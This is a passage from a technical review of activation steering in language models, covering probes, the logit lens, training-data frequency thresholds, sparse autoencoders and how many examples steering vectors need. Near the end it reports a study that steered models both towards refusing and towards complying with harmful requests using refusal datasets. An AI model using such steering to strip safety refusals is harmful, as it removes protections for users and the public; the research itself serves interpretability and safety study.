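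An ordinary linear classifier did not help in choosing which layer to steer. Its accuracy exceeded 93 per cent at every layer for all five broad families, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. Billa attributes this to the large number of dimensions (2,304), a problem that Braun's classifiers also had.

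The classifier's 93 per cent accuracy may be even weaker evidence than that. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the steering target as their answer, so always predicting "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time. Across the five families, the same strategy would score between 88 and 99 per cent. If Billa trained the classifier on these same groups, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the early layers contain. Tiwari and colleagues make a more convincing case against trusting probes, because they changed the activations and checked the effect on the answers.

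### Alignment with the output

Billa explains the correlations by what happens to a steering vector when it reaches the output layer. If C stands for the final normalisation and output layer, h for an activation and d for the steering vector, then roughly

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering adds C(d), the scores the output layer produces from the steering vector alone, to the original scores. Steering makes the target word more likely if C(d) gives that word a high score, but if C(d) favours unrelated words, steering either doesn't help or makes the output worse.

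Suppose a model has three numbers in its stream, and its output layer scores "Paris" by the first and "London" by the second. Ignoring normalisation, adding (2, −1, 0) just before the output layer raises the "Paris" score by 2 and lowers the "London" score by 1, which makes the odds of "Paris" over "London" about 20 times higher. Adding (0, 0, 5) changes neither score, although a probe could easily read the third number.

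Several results fit this account. In three models, C(d)'s score for the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. The account also explains an exception in Gemma, where the logit lens reached 27 per cent for even and odd numbers, but steering towards "odd" raised that word's probability by less than one percentage point. The steering vector gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than it gave "odd". *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found something similar for single features of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 models. Features steered well when their associated words matched their effect on the generated text, but rather badly when they only responded to the right kind of input, even if they looked relevant.

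The approximation is good only near the end of the network. Several layers earlier, adding (0, 0, 5) could have a large effect if a later layer uses the third number to compute what it writes into the first. Billa's outcome measure also favours output alignment, because it is the probability of one particular word. In one demonstration, steering successfully pushed Gemma towards a word, but it's hard to call the dialogue's result control over a concept, since the continuation of "The capital of England is" became "Paris, the capital of France is Paris".

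### Three regimes and the evidence for them

Billa predicts how well steering will work in each of the three regimes. If even the nonlinear probe fails, the concept is unrepresented and no method can steer it. If only the logit lens fails, the concept is unaligned, and a difference-of-means vector will not move it, but a more sophisticated method might. If the lens succeeds, simple steering should work. As a rule of thumb, Billa expects negligible effects when the lens peaks below 5 per cent and viable steering above 10 per cent.

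The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 depend heavily on concepts that score low on both measures. In Gemma, 12 of the 24 controlled families had a peak below 10 per cent, and steering moved none of them by more than 2.4 points. Among the other 12, the correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.52. In Pythia-2.8B, it drops to 0.50 among nine families. With so few families, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the other three models, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. Billa acknowledges this floor effect and describes the models with stronger results as larger, but one of the three, Qwen-1.5B, is the smallest of the five. The logit lens seems good at identifying concepts that this kind of steering cannot move, but how well it ranks the rest depends on the model.

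Geography is Billa's main example of an unaligned concept, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. The nonlinear probe got every answer right, while Gemma got 60 per cent. The model may have the missing facts but fail to express them, or the probe, which has about 2.4 million parameters, may have learned some of the answers during its own training. A fifth of the prompts were held out for testing, but they may involve countries that also appeared in the training prompts, and Billa reports no control task for this probe.

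The gap does not show that the encoding is nonlinear either. Billa also tried a tuned lens, which applies a trained linear correction before the output layer, and it raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26 to 70 per cent. Steering at that layer worked too, raising the probability of the target answer by 8 percentage points in one analysis and 24 in another. Much of the geographical information was therefore linear and steerable at layer 22, but the output layer could not yet decode it correctly.

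An experiment on medical exam questions shows how the unaligned label can hide other causes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished the failed answers from correct ones with 81.5 per cent accuracy. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions, but none reliably improved the exam score and some lowered it, although the same code did steer refusal.

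The failure signal mostly develops while the model is writing its answer, so a vector has little to correct at the start. A related probe that separated these failures from other kinds of error scored 71.6 per cent at the end of an answer and 54.4 per cent at the end of the question, where chance is 50. This timing is a more likely explanation than Liu's, which is that the signal is present but not aligned with the output. Liu cites a logit-lens accuracy of 58.6 per cent, but that figure comes from projecting activations onto the difference-of-means direction and choosing the best cut-off, which doesn't involve the output layer. The right correction also differs from question to question, and a fixed vector can't adapt to that. A small trained network that adapted the steering to each activation did better, gaining 2.8 percentage points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right ones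 wrong.

Billa inferred, but did not demonstrate, that no method can work on an unrepresented concept. The steering tests used only difference-of-means vectors. For the controlled families that steering did not move, Billa gives logit-lens results but no nonlinear-probe results, so we can't tell whether they were unrepresented or unaligned. Gemma presumably represents the difference between "dangerous" and "safe", even though the logit lens scored zero on it. The best candidates for real absence were two non-transformer models, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, which got every arithmetic question wrong, but Billa did not try to steer them.

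*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides direct evidence against the claim as Billa states it. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's opposite. Nadaf computed each steering vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with 15 worked examples, then added the vector to prompts without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens almost never placed the right answer in its top ten at any layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the lens succeeded at most 5.6 per cent of the time at any layer. The lens succeeded and steering failed in only three combinations.

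Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe on unsteered activations, with a control task. The probe recovered the answers in five of the ten cases. In the other five, no decoder recovered them, yet steering still reached 46 to 90 per cent.

Those five cases are weaker evidence than they seem that the information is absent. Three concern the colours of objects, where so few answers are possible that control probes scored 88 to 99 per cent on shuffled labels. Nadaf was right not to credit the probe with finding colour information, but with control scores that high, the comparison could not have shown that the information was present either. The other two cases, first letters in Llama and synonyms in Mistral, used probes trained on only about 70 different words.

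Even so, Nadaf's experiment exposes a flaw in concluding that a model lacks a concept because a probe can't find it in unsteered activations. The model may not compute a country's capital until something in the input or activations triggers it. A vector taken from prompts with worked examples can do this, and the later layers then compute the capital. Steering also succeeded more often on tasks that the model could already partly do without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), so the vectors seem to redirect existing abilities. Steering is therefore limited by what the weights can compute from a steered activation, which a probe on unsteered activations can miss.

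The difference between an instruction and an answer also helps explain why refusal steers well from middle layers. Billa's vectors mostly represent answers, such as "Paris" or "Spanish", and a push towards an answer only works if the output layer can decode it. Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, and even the successful ones produced meaningless words when Nadaf put them through the output layer. Refusal is more like an instruction, in that a middle layer can mark a request as one to decline and later layers turn that mark into "I can't help with that".

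Billa's refusal test does not contradict this, because it did not use the logit lens. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well activations on harmful and harmless requests separate along the refusal direction. They separated with 98.8 per cent accuracy at the middle layer, and across eight layers, separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. Separation was therefore a useful predictor of steering for refusal, although the same kind of measure had been very uninformative for sequences and geography.

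### Steering a model with built-in concepts

Estimating a concept's direction from examples adds errors, so it helps to look at a model whose directions don't have to be estimated. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, which writes by filling in masked tokens block by block. During training, they labelled text with more than 33,000 concepts and made the model pass its predictions through a layer in which each concept has its own direction. The output layer reads these directions linearly. To steer the model, they add a concept's direction at every layer from a chosen depth onwards. They calibrate the strength by how far the added direction can raise any token's score.

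They tested 72 random concepts and had a language model judge the results from 0 to 2, for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and penalises a method that does badly on either:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt with the concept's name and description | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
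| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steered text expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted text, but its quality was much lower. It was only about 0.14 points worse than unsteered text, so most of the gap came from the prompt improving the writing, possibly by giving the model a subject to write about.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the lower quality to the model never having been trained with injected vectors. They later added short training phases in which it had to respond to injections. Compared with an otherwise identical run without them, these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. This suggests that the model needed training to write well with a vector injected more than it needed a better direction. The final model's harmonic mean was 1.148, still marginally below what prompting had achieved before the extra training.

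Before those phases, steering also failed completely on roughly a third of the less frequent concepts. The model's own activation for the concept stayed near zero at every steering strength tested, even though each concept had its own direction and the output layer could read it.

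## How often must a concept appear in training before a model represents it usably?

Steering failed on about a third of the less frequent concepts in Steerling-8B, so a concept may need to appear a certain number of times in training before steering works on it. For simple facts, the best estimate of that number is an average of one to four thousand mentions, depending on the model. Nobody has found a comparable number for abstract concepts or styles of behaviour, and for some of them the number of mentions predicts very little.

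Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) made the estimate in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by studying facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to Paris. These facts are relatively easy to count because when both names appear in a text, the relation between them often does too. Sarcasm is harder to count because someone would have to recognise every sarcastic sentence.

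### From country to capital

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a model represents each relation in a simple form, using a method called a linear relational embedding. For capitals, this is a formula that starts from the model's activation for a country and predicts what the model will answer when asked for the capital. Let s be the activation at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector that the output layer turns into "Paris". The layers in between compute a complicated function, o = F(s). The embedding replaces it with

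o ≈ Ws + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every country.

W and b both come from eight example countries. Each example has a Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s) − Js.

Suppose s and o are single numbers and the layers square their input. Two examples at s = 1 and s = 3 have slopes of 2 and 6, which average to W = 4. The average of 1 − 2 and 9 − 18 gives b = −5. For a new subject at s = 2, the formula predicts 3, close to the model's output of 4. At s = 10, the formula predicts 35, but the model outputs 100. The formula works only if F is nearly a straight line over the subjects' range.

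Merullo and colleagues scored each embedding in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same word as the model. Causality is how often the formula can be used to change the model's answer. For example, to change "Paris" to "Tokyo", the experimenter runs the formula backwards to find the change to the "France" activation that should produce the new answer, makes that change, and lets the model continue. They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may give the same word for almost every subject, which a formula can easily match.

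A causality score is high only if later layers respond to the edit, so it is better evidence about steering than a probe's accuracy. But each edit is tailored to one pair of subjects, and a single fixed vector may still fail to steer a relation with a high score.

### Counting facts through pretraining

Merullo and colleagues analysed 24 factual relations, including capitals, company headquarters and people's mothers. They excluded a 25th, the continent on which a landmark stands, because 74 per cent of its answers were Antarctica. They tested OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For the OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

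OLMo's developers published its training data in a form that lets others reconstruct the exact batches. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often a subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris", had appeared in the same training sequence by each checkpoint. For GPT-J they had only counts over whole documents, but on OLMo's data the document counts agreed almost perfectly with the sequence counts.

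Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, 0.66 with the subjects' own frequency, and 0.59 with the objects'. So reading about France and Paris together seems to help a model more than reading a great deal about either.

Merullo and colleagues counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear when its causality score exceeded 0.9. Relations typically reached that score once their subject-object pairs had appeared together in the training data about 4,000 times on average for OLMo-1B, 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J. Because these figures are averages over a whole relation, a few famous pairs could account for most of the mentions, so we can't infer how often a model must read any one fact.

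The stage of training mattered much less than the number of mentions. The first checkpoint came after 2 per cent of OLMo-7B's training, but relations that had already passed the threshold were very likely to score highly. Suppose the pairs in one relation reach 1,000 mentions by that checkpoint, while those in another take the full 2 trillion tokens. The model has had almost 50 times as much general training when the second relation reaches 1,000. If general training made relations linear, the second relation should score much higher, but the researchers found no sign of that.

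This suggests that if a model lacks a usable representation of a relation, training it longer on other text probably won't help. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they could not afford to train models on altered data. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent. Three models are also too few to tell whether OLMo-7B's lower threshold comes from its size.

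The paper's abstract says that linear forms appear "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, so some relations are linear at lower counts. Its conclusion is worded less carefully and says that frequencies below the threshold will not produce linear forms.

A model may also know a relation quite well even when the relation is below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given five examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, although causality was only 44 per cent. The relation is therefore present, but the model may encode it nonlinearly, or the method may have missed a linear encoding. Causality also exceeded accuracy at one point during training, reaching 65 per cent for foods and their countries of origin while accuracy was still 42 per cent.

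Merullo and colleagues then used the embeddings from some relations to train a regression model that estimated how often the objects in other relations had appeared in the training data. About 70 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than when it used only the language model's accuracy and answer probabilities. Individual estimates could be badly wrong. For Princess Diana, whose name appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The regression was also barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and object appeared together, which is the count the thresholds are based on.

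### How much depends on the method

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether models represent common concepts linearly more often, or whether current methods find those representations more easily. Two papers give some reason to suspect the methods. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues trained a linear probe to match a model's answer probabilities directly, without Jacobians. They found linear relations in a Llama and a Gemma model that linear relational embeddings had missed. Verb tense and truthfulness were the clearest linear properties. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more data per relation and a different training objective, and also found linear encoding where earlier work, using Jacobians from a few examples, had reported none. The thresholds might be lower with better methods.

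High scores can also mislead. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted embeddings to 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for capitals and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. For some relations, the formula had only a few possible answers. When the question was which university someone attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could match it without identifying any university. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a formula fitted to one relation often works on others that share a broad property, such as involving countries. The paper suggests that these formulas pick out the broad property rather than the specific relation.

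Rohweder and colleagues also offer an explanation that could link frequency to linearity. They built a readout of the model's likely continuations of a neutral prompt, "France is known for", which did not specify the relation being tested. The higher this readout ranked the model's eventual answers, the higher faithfulness tended to be (rank correlation 0.74). So a relation tends to be linear when the subject's name already brings up the answer, as "France" brings up Paris but most people's names don't bring up their fathers. The answer word's overall frequency barely correlated with faithfulness (−0.11).

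This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that how often two things are mentioned together matters most. If a country and its capital often appear together, computing the capital as soon as the country's name appears will help the model predict the next words. But Rohweder and colleagues did not use joint counts in their main analysis, so this link between the two results is plausible but unproven.

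### Toxicity, truth and other abstract concepts

Much less evidence exists for concepts that are not simple facts. When Merullo and colleagues tested eight common-sense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality fell to 0.42. They suspect that this was partly because their counts missed relevant text, since a text can explain what historians do without putting "researching history" next to "historian".

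The best evidence about a behavioural concept comes from an experiment that changed the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added toxic text from the forum 4chan, raising its share of the training data from zero to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained each version twice.

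Li and colleagues expected toxicity to be easier to steer when it was more common, based on their results from a toy transformer. The transformer's residual stream had only 4 dimensions to represent 12 features, so the features' directions overlapped. They measured this overlap as the absolute cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's. It was greatest for rare features and fell as those features became more common. A rare concept should therefore be harder to steer without disturbing others.

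In Olmo-1B, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the version with 25 per cent toxic text than in the clean one. That is a small gain, but the toxic version also had more attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) on which probes did especially well, and these are the heads that the researchers steered. They pushed 30 of them away from toxicity at three strengths. This table compares the clean version with the one trained on 10 per cent toxic text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text:

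| Method | Toxigen: clean / toxic | RTP: clean / toxic | Loss: clean / toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

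The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without intervention, but less toxic once steered or prompted. Part of that advantage is because steering affected this model more overall, as its larger rise in loss shows. A fairer comparison is between strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the toxic-trained one, which give similar losses (2.88 and 2.85). At those settings, the toxic-trained model does much better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The extra exposure therefore seems to have made toxicity easier to control, though by less than it appears from the rows of the table.

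Above 10 per cent forum posts, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. The experiment also does not establish the minimum amount a model needs, because 10 per cent already meant about two billion tokens.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labelled texts by a criterion, a second model wrote a rule to explain the labels, and the researchers checked whether the rule gave the same labels on other texts. How capable a model had to be to pass this test for a criterion was unrelated to how often the words in the criterion's name appear in training data. For some criteria with common names, such as "active voice", only the more capable models passed.

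This conflicts less with Li and colleagues than it may seem to, because Spangher and colleagues counted names of concepts, while Li and colleagues added examples of them. Jokes with surprise endings are rarely labeled as such, and toxic posts seldom contain the word "toxic", so searching a training set for an abstract concept's name is probably a poor way to predict whether a model represents the concept. Spangher and colleagues also tested how well models can put a criterion into words, rather than whether the activations contain it.

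Even an exact count of examples might not be enough. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied how a model comes to separate true from false statements. They trained small transformers on pairs of simple facts in which either both facts were correct or both were random. A model that notices that the first fact is wrong can stop expecting the second to be right. If a share ρ of the pairs is true, and there are very many possible answers, tracking truth improves the model's prediction of the second fact by

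H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

Learning whether a pair is true or false provides an average of one bit of information when half the pairs are false, and about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is. In the main setting, one pair in a hundred was false, and the model still learned a direction for truth. It memorised the individual facts within a few steps and separated true from false much later.

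In this account, a model learns to represent truth because false statements cluster together, which makes truth useful for predicting what comes next. In a collection of news articles with factuality labels, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. If the same number of falsehoods were scattered at random, tracking truth would not help the model's predictions in this way.

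### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can miss rare concepts that a model represents, because the autoencoder has its own frequency threshold. An autoencoder with a million features minimizes its error by assigning them to roughly the million most common concepts. In autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. This pattern held for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

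The autoencoders and the model learned from similar text, so a missing feature could mean that the concept was too rare for the autoencoder, the model, or both to learn. In at least some cases, the model had learned concepts that the autoencoder missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but its largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, showed that training an autoencoder further can recover some of the concepts it misses. They took an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma-2b and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text. Using the logit lens to check which words its features favoured, they found that the features covered many more rare physics words than those of an autoencoder trained further on general text. Gemma's own weights had not changed, so information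 about these words must already have been in its activations. The logit lens is a crude test of whether a feature represents a concept, but the result is a good reason not to call a concept absent just because an autoencoder has no feature for it.

### When a prompt fails but the model has the skill

A failed prompt can be just as misleading. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) followed small image generators through training. The models saw large red, large blue and small red circles, and then had to draw small blue circles, which were not in their training data. The prompts were numbers specifying size and colour, not words.

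The training data had 2,048 images of each kind of circle, but the models learned size and colour at different speeds. They learned a concept faster when changing it altered the image more, a sensitivity Park and colleagues call the concept signal. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made colour quicker to learn, and increasing the gap between large and small did the same for size. Before a model had learned to combine size and colour, it tended to draw something from its training data, such as a large blue circle.

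As training went on, the researchers also tested each model by adding or subtracting the internal component for a concept such as "blue", much like a steering vector, and, separately, by exaggerating the colour value in the prompt. Both methods consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts began to work at about 8,000 steps in some of the five runs and never worked in the others. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the model the prompt-processing part of a fully trained one, ordinary prompts also worked from about 6,000 steps. The earlier version could already draw the circles but had not yet learned to connect the prompt to that skill.

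An experiment with photographs of celebrities had a similar result. Changing the model's internal state could make it produce women with hats after about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts never did so in 2 million steps.

Anyone who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the combination was absent. Before about 6,000 steps, however, none of the methods worked. It is therefore more reasonable to conclude that a concept is absent when several different methods fail than when one does, although these were toy models with only a few concepts.

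In language models, prompting can also start to work earlier in training than steering does. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder. Prompts could make the model express anger well before steering could, and steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly.

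Rarity probably doesn't explain this delay, since the first two thirds of training must include many angry passages. The test may explain part of it. She and colleagues gave every checkpoint a little extra training in following instructions, which may have made prompting more effective, and used the same steering strength throughout, which may have been wrong for the earlier checkpoints.

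## Do more examples or a stronger push make up for a weak representation?

When a steering vector fails, someone who can't retrain the model can easily average over more examples or raise the strength α. Whether either helps depends on why the vector failed. If it was built from too few examples, it may have missed a usable direction, and more examples will fix that. But if no single direction controls the concept, more examples only give a more accurate estimate of a direction that doesn't work, and a larger α pushes the model further along it.

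### How many examples a vector needs

Suppose we have n pairs of texts, one with the concept and a matching one without it, and subtract their activations. Each difference equals μ + e, where μ is the average over all the pairs one could ever collect, and e is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Let V be the total variance of the differences, which is the average squared length of e. The steering vector is the mean of the n differences:

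v = μ + ē

If the pairs are independent, their peculiarities partly cancel, and the average squared length of ē is V/n. When the noise spreads over many dimensions, ē is also nearly perpendicular to μ. The two then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle with v as the long side, so ‖v‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + V/n. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is ‖μ‖/‖v‖, or

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + V/(n‖μ‖²)).

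This is the earlier formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, with ‖μ‖²/V in place of the ratio. How many examples a concept needs depends only on V/‖μ‖²:

| Pairs | V/‖μ‖² = 10 | V/‖μ‖² = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

For the first concept, going from 50 pairs to 250 hardly changes the vector. For the second, the vector is still mostly noise at 250 pairs, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4,300 pairs, compared with 43 for the first. So more examples can produce an accurate vector for a faint concept if there is a consistent difference to find.

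A larger α can't reduce the noise relative to the signal the way more pairs do, because it scales both equally. For every unit that v moves an activation in the right direction, it also moves the activation √(V/(n‖μ‖²)) units sideways. At any α, that is 0.2 units for the first concept with 250 pairs and 2 for the second.

Comparing two vectors, each built from half of the pairs, shows which case applies. With m pairs in each half, the expected cosine between the vectors is about 1/(1 + V/(m‖μ‖²)). With 125 pairs in each half, it would be 0.93 for the first concept and 0.11 for the second. If the cosine is low, collecting more data is worthwhile. If it is high and the vector still doesn't steer the model, the problem is something other than too few pairs.

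An accurate estimate of the average difference, μ, can still be a poor guide to individual cases. Suppose formality raises the first number in the stream by 3 in emails and lowers it by 1 in speeches, and half the pairs come from each. The average difference is (1, 0) and V is 4. With 250 pairs, the cosine is 0.99, so the estimate is nearly perfect. But adding (1, 0) to a speech makes it less formal, and more pairs won't change that.

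### What happened when researchers added examples

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* has the best data on how quickly steering vectors converge as examples are added. For each of 36 datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. On most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

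These figures are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the differences were pure noise, the average of 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the average of all 500. But the correction is small for datasets that converge this well. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93 against the true average.

The vectors for the more steerable datasets settled with fewer pairs. This adds little new information, because on those datasets the difference from a single pair already agreed with the average, so vectors built from small subsets of pairs must agree with it too.

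Estimation error was small even on the datasets where steering worked badly. A typical difference there was a little over four times as long as the steering vector, which puts V/‖μ‖² at 15 or somewhat more. With the 250 pairs that Braun normally used, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.97, so the vectors were close to the true average difference. Yet on the worst dataset, steering moved half of the inputs the wrong way. Ten times as many examples of the same kind would have produced nearly the same vectors and, presumably, nearly the same failures.

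The gains from adding examples also level off early in other work. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Without steering, one 7-billion-parameter model pruned by 60 per cent finished 34.2 per cent of its answers to programming problems. Steering raised this to between 52.9 and 57.6 per cent, whether the vector came from 50 examples per class, 100, or the full set.

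In robot control, one successful attempt has been enough to steer a model towards completing a task. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compared a model's activations during successful and failed attempts at a task. On one task, where the model had succeeded once and failed 14 times, steering raised its success rate from 7 to 60 per cent. One attempt presumably supplies activations from many moments, and the 14 failures supplied most of the information about what to avoid. Because the model could already do the task occasionally, the result shows that a rare behaviour can be easy to steer, but not that one example can make up for a missing concept.

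More examples can also make a vector usable at higher strength. Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to build each vector and tried coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose, and the text became incoherent only at higher coefficients. They conclude that about 10 examples capture the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise enough to allow a stronger push.

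The formula predicts this pattern. If V/‖μ‖² is 10, a vector from 10 pairs moves activations as far sideways as it does in the right direction, while one from 100 pairs moves them a third as far sideways as in the right direction. The noisier vector is also about a third longer, so the same coefficient gives a bigger push, and part of the difference in the best coefficient comes from this difference in length.

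However, Bas and Novak plotted this result for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so it is unclear how far it generalises. Their 200 examples per behaviour were also not independent, because they came from combining 5 positive and 5 negative prompts with 20 questions. Adding questions averages out the quirks of individual questions, but any quirk shared by the five positive prompts stays in the vector no matter how many questions are added. Adding a sixth prompt may therefore help more than adding another 20 questions.

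### A small gain that saturates early

Reaching full performance with few examples matters little if full performance is poor. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of controlling Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. They used up to 72 pairs of texts (144 texts) per concept, then repeated the test on 50 concepts with only 6, 12, 36 or 72 texts. They measured performance as the harmonic mean of three judged scores, each from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency.

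On the 9-billion-parameter model, difference of means kept a relatively large share of its full-data improvement with only a few examples, while several methods with trained parameters, including LoRA, needed more. But even with all 144 texts, difference of means improved the score much less than prompting did. On a separate set of English prompts, it improved the score by 0.35 on the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.22 on the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.03 and 0.84 for a prompt written by another language model.

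Yang and colleagues also built vectors from five different samples of 24 texts per concept. With difference of means, the average gain was 0.21 on the larger model and 0.03 on the smaller one. The smaller model may therefore need more examples, but the comparison with the full-data gains is rough because this test used different prompts and settings. Yang and colleagues also kept the strength that had worked best with all 144 texts. If small datasets work best at lower strengths, as Bas and Novak found, the test understates what a few examples can do.

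### Do examples from the model's own training data help?

When adding more examples no longer helps, using better ones might. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) proposed taking examples from the model's fine-tuning data. This is plausible for refusal because the model learned when to refuse from those examples, so its activations on them may show the relevant difference more clearly than its activations on unfamiliar text.

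They tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. The control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model but is not publicly known to have trained on any of the datasets they used. From each of seven safety datasets, they took 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers. Each vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 16.

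Bodin and colleagues then steered the models towards complying with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. They tried every whole-number strength in a fixed range and counted a success if any of them switched the answer without garbling it. The score averages the success rates for the two directions:

| Source of examples | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
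|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, other rows | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The three datasets from Tülu's training data beat the other four by an average of 0.066 on Tülu and 0.090 on the control model. If the advantage came from having trained on the examples, it should have been smaller or absent on the control model. CoCoNot provides a closer comparison because only some of its rows were in Tülu's training data, and the two kinds of rows scored almost the same. Most of the gap on Tülu also comes from one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the gap falls from 0.066 to 0.012.

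These three datasets make good vectors, seemingly because of what they contain and not because of the model's prior exposure to them. The choice of dataset clearly matters, since with the same number of examples, WildGuardMix scored 0.990 and Do-Not-Answer 0.730. Adding examples made much less difference. On Tülu, vectors from random draws of 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers averaged 0.966, and a vector from the whole pool scored 0.973.

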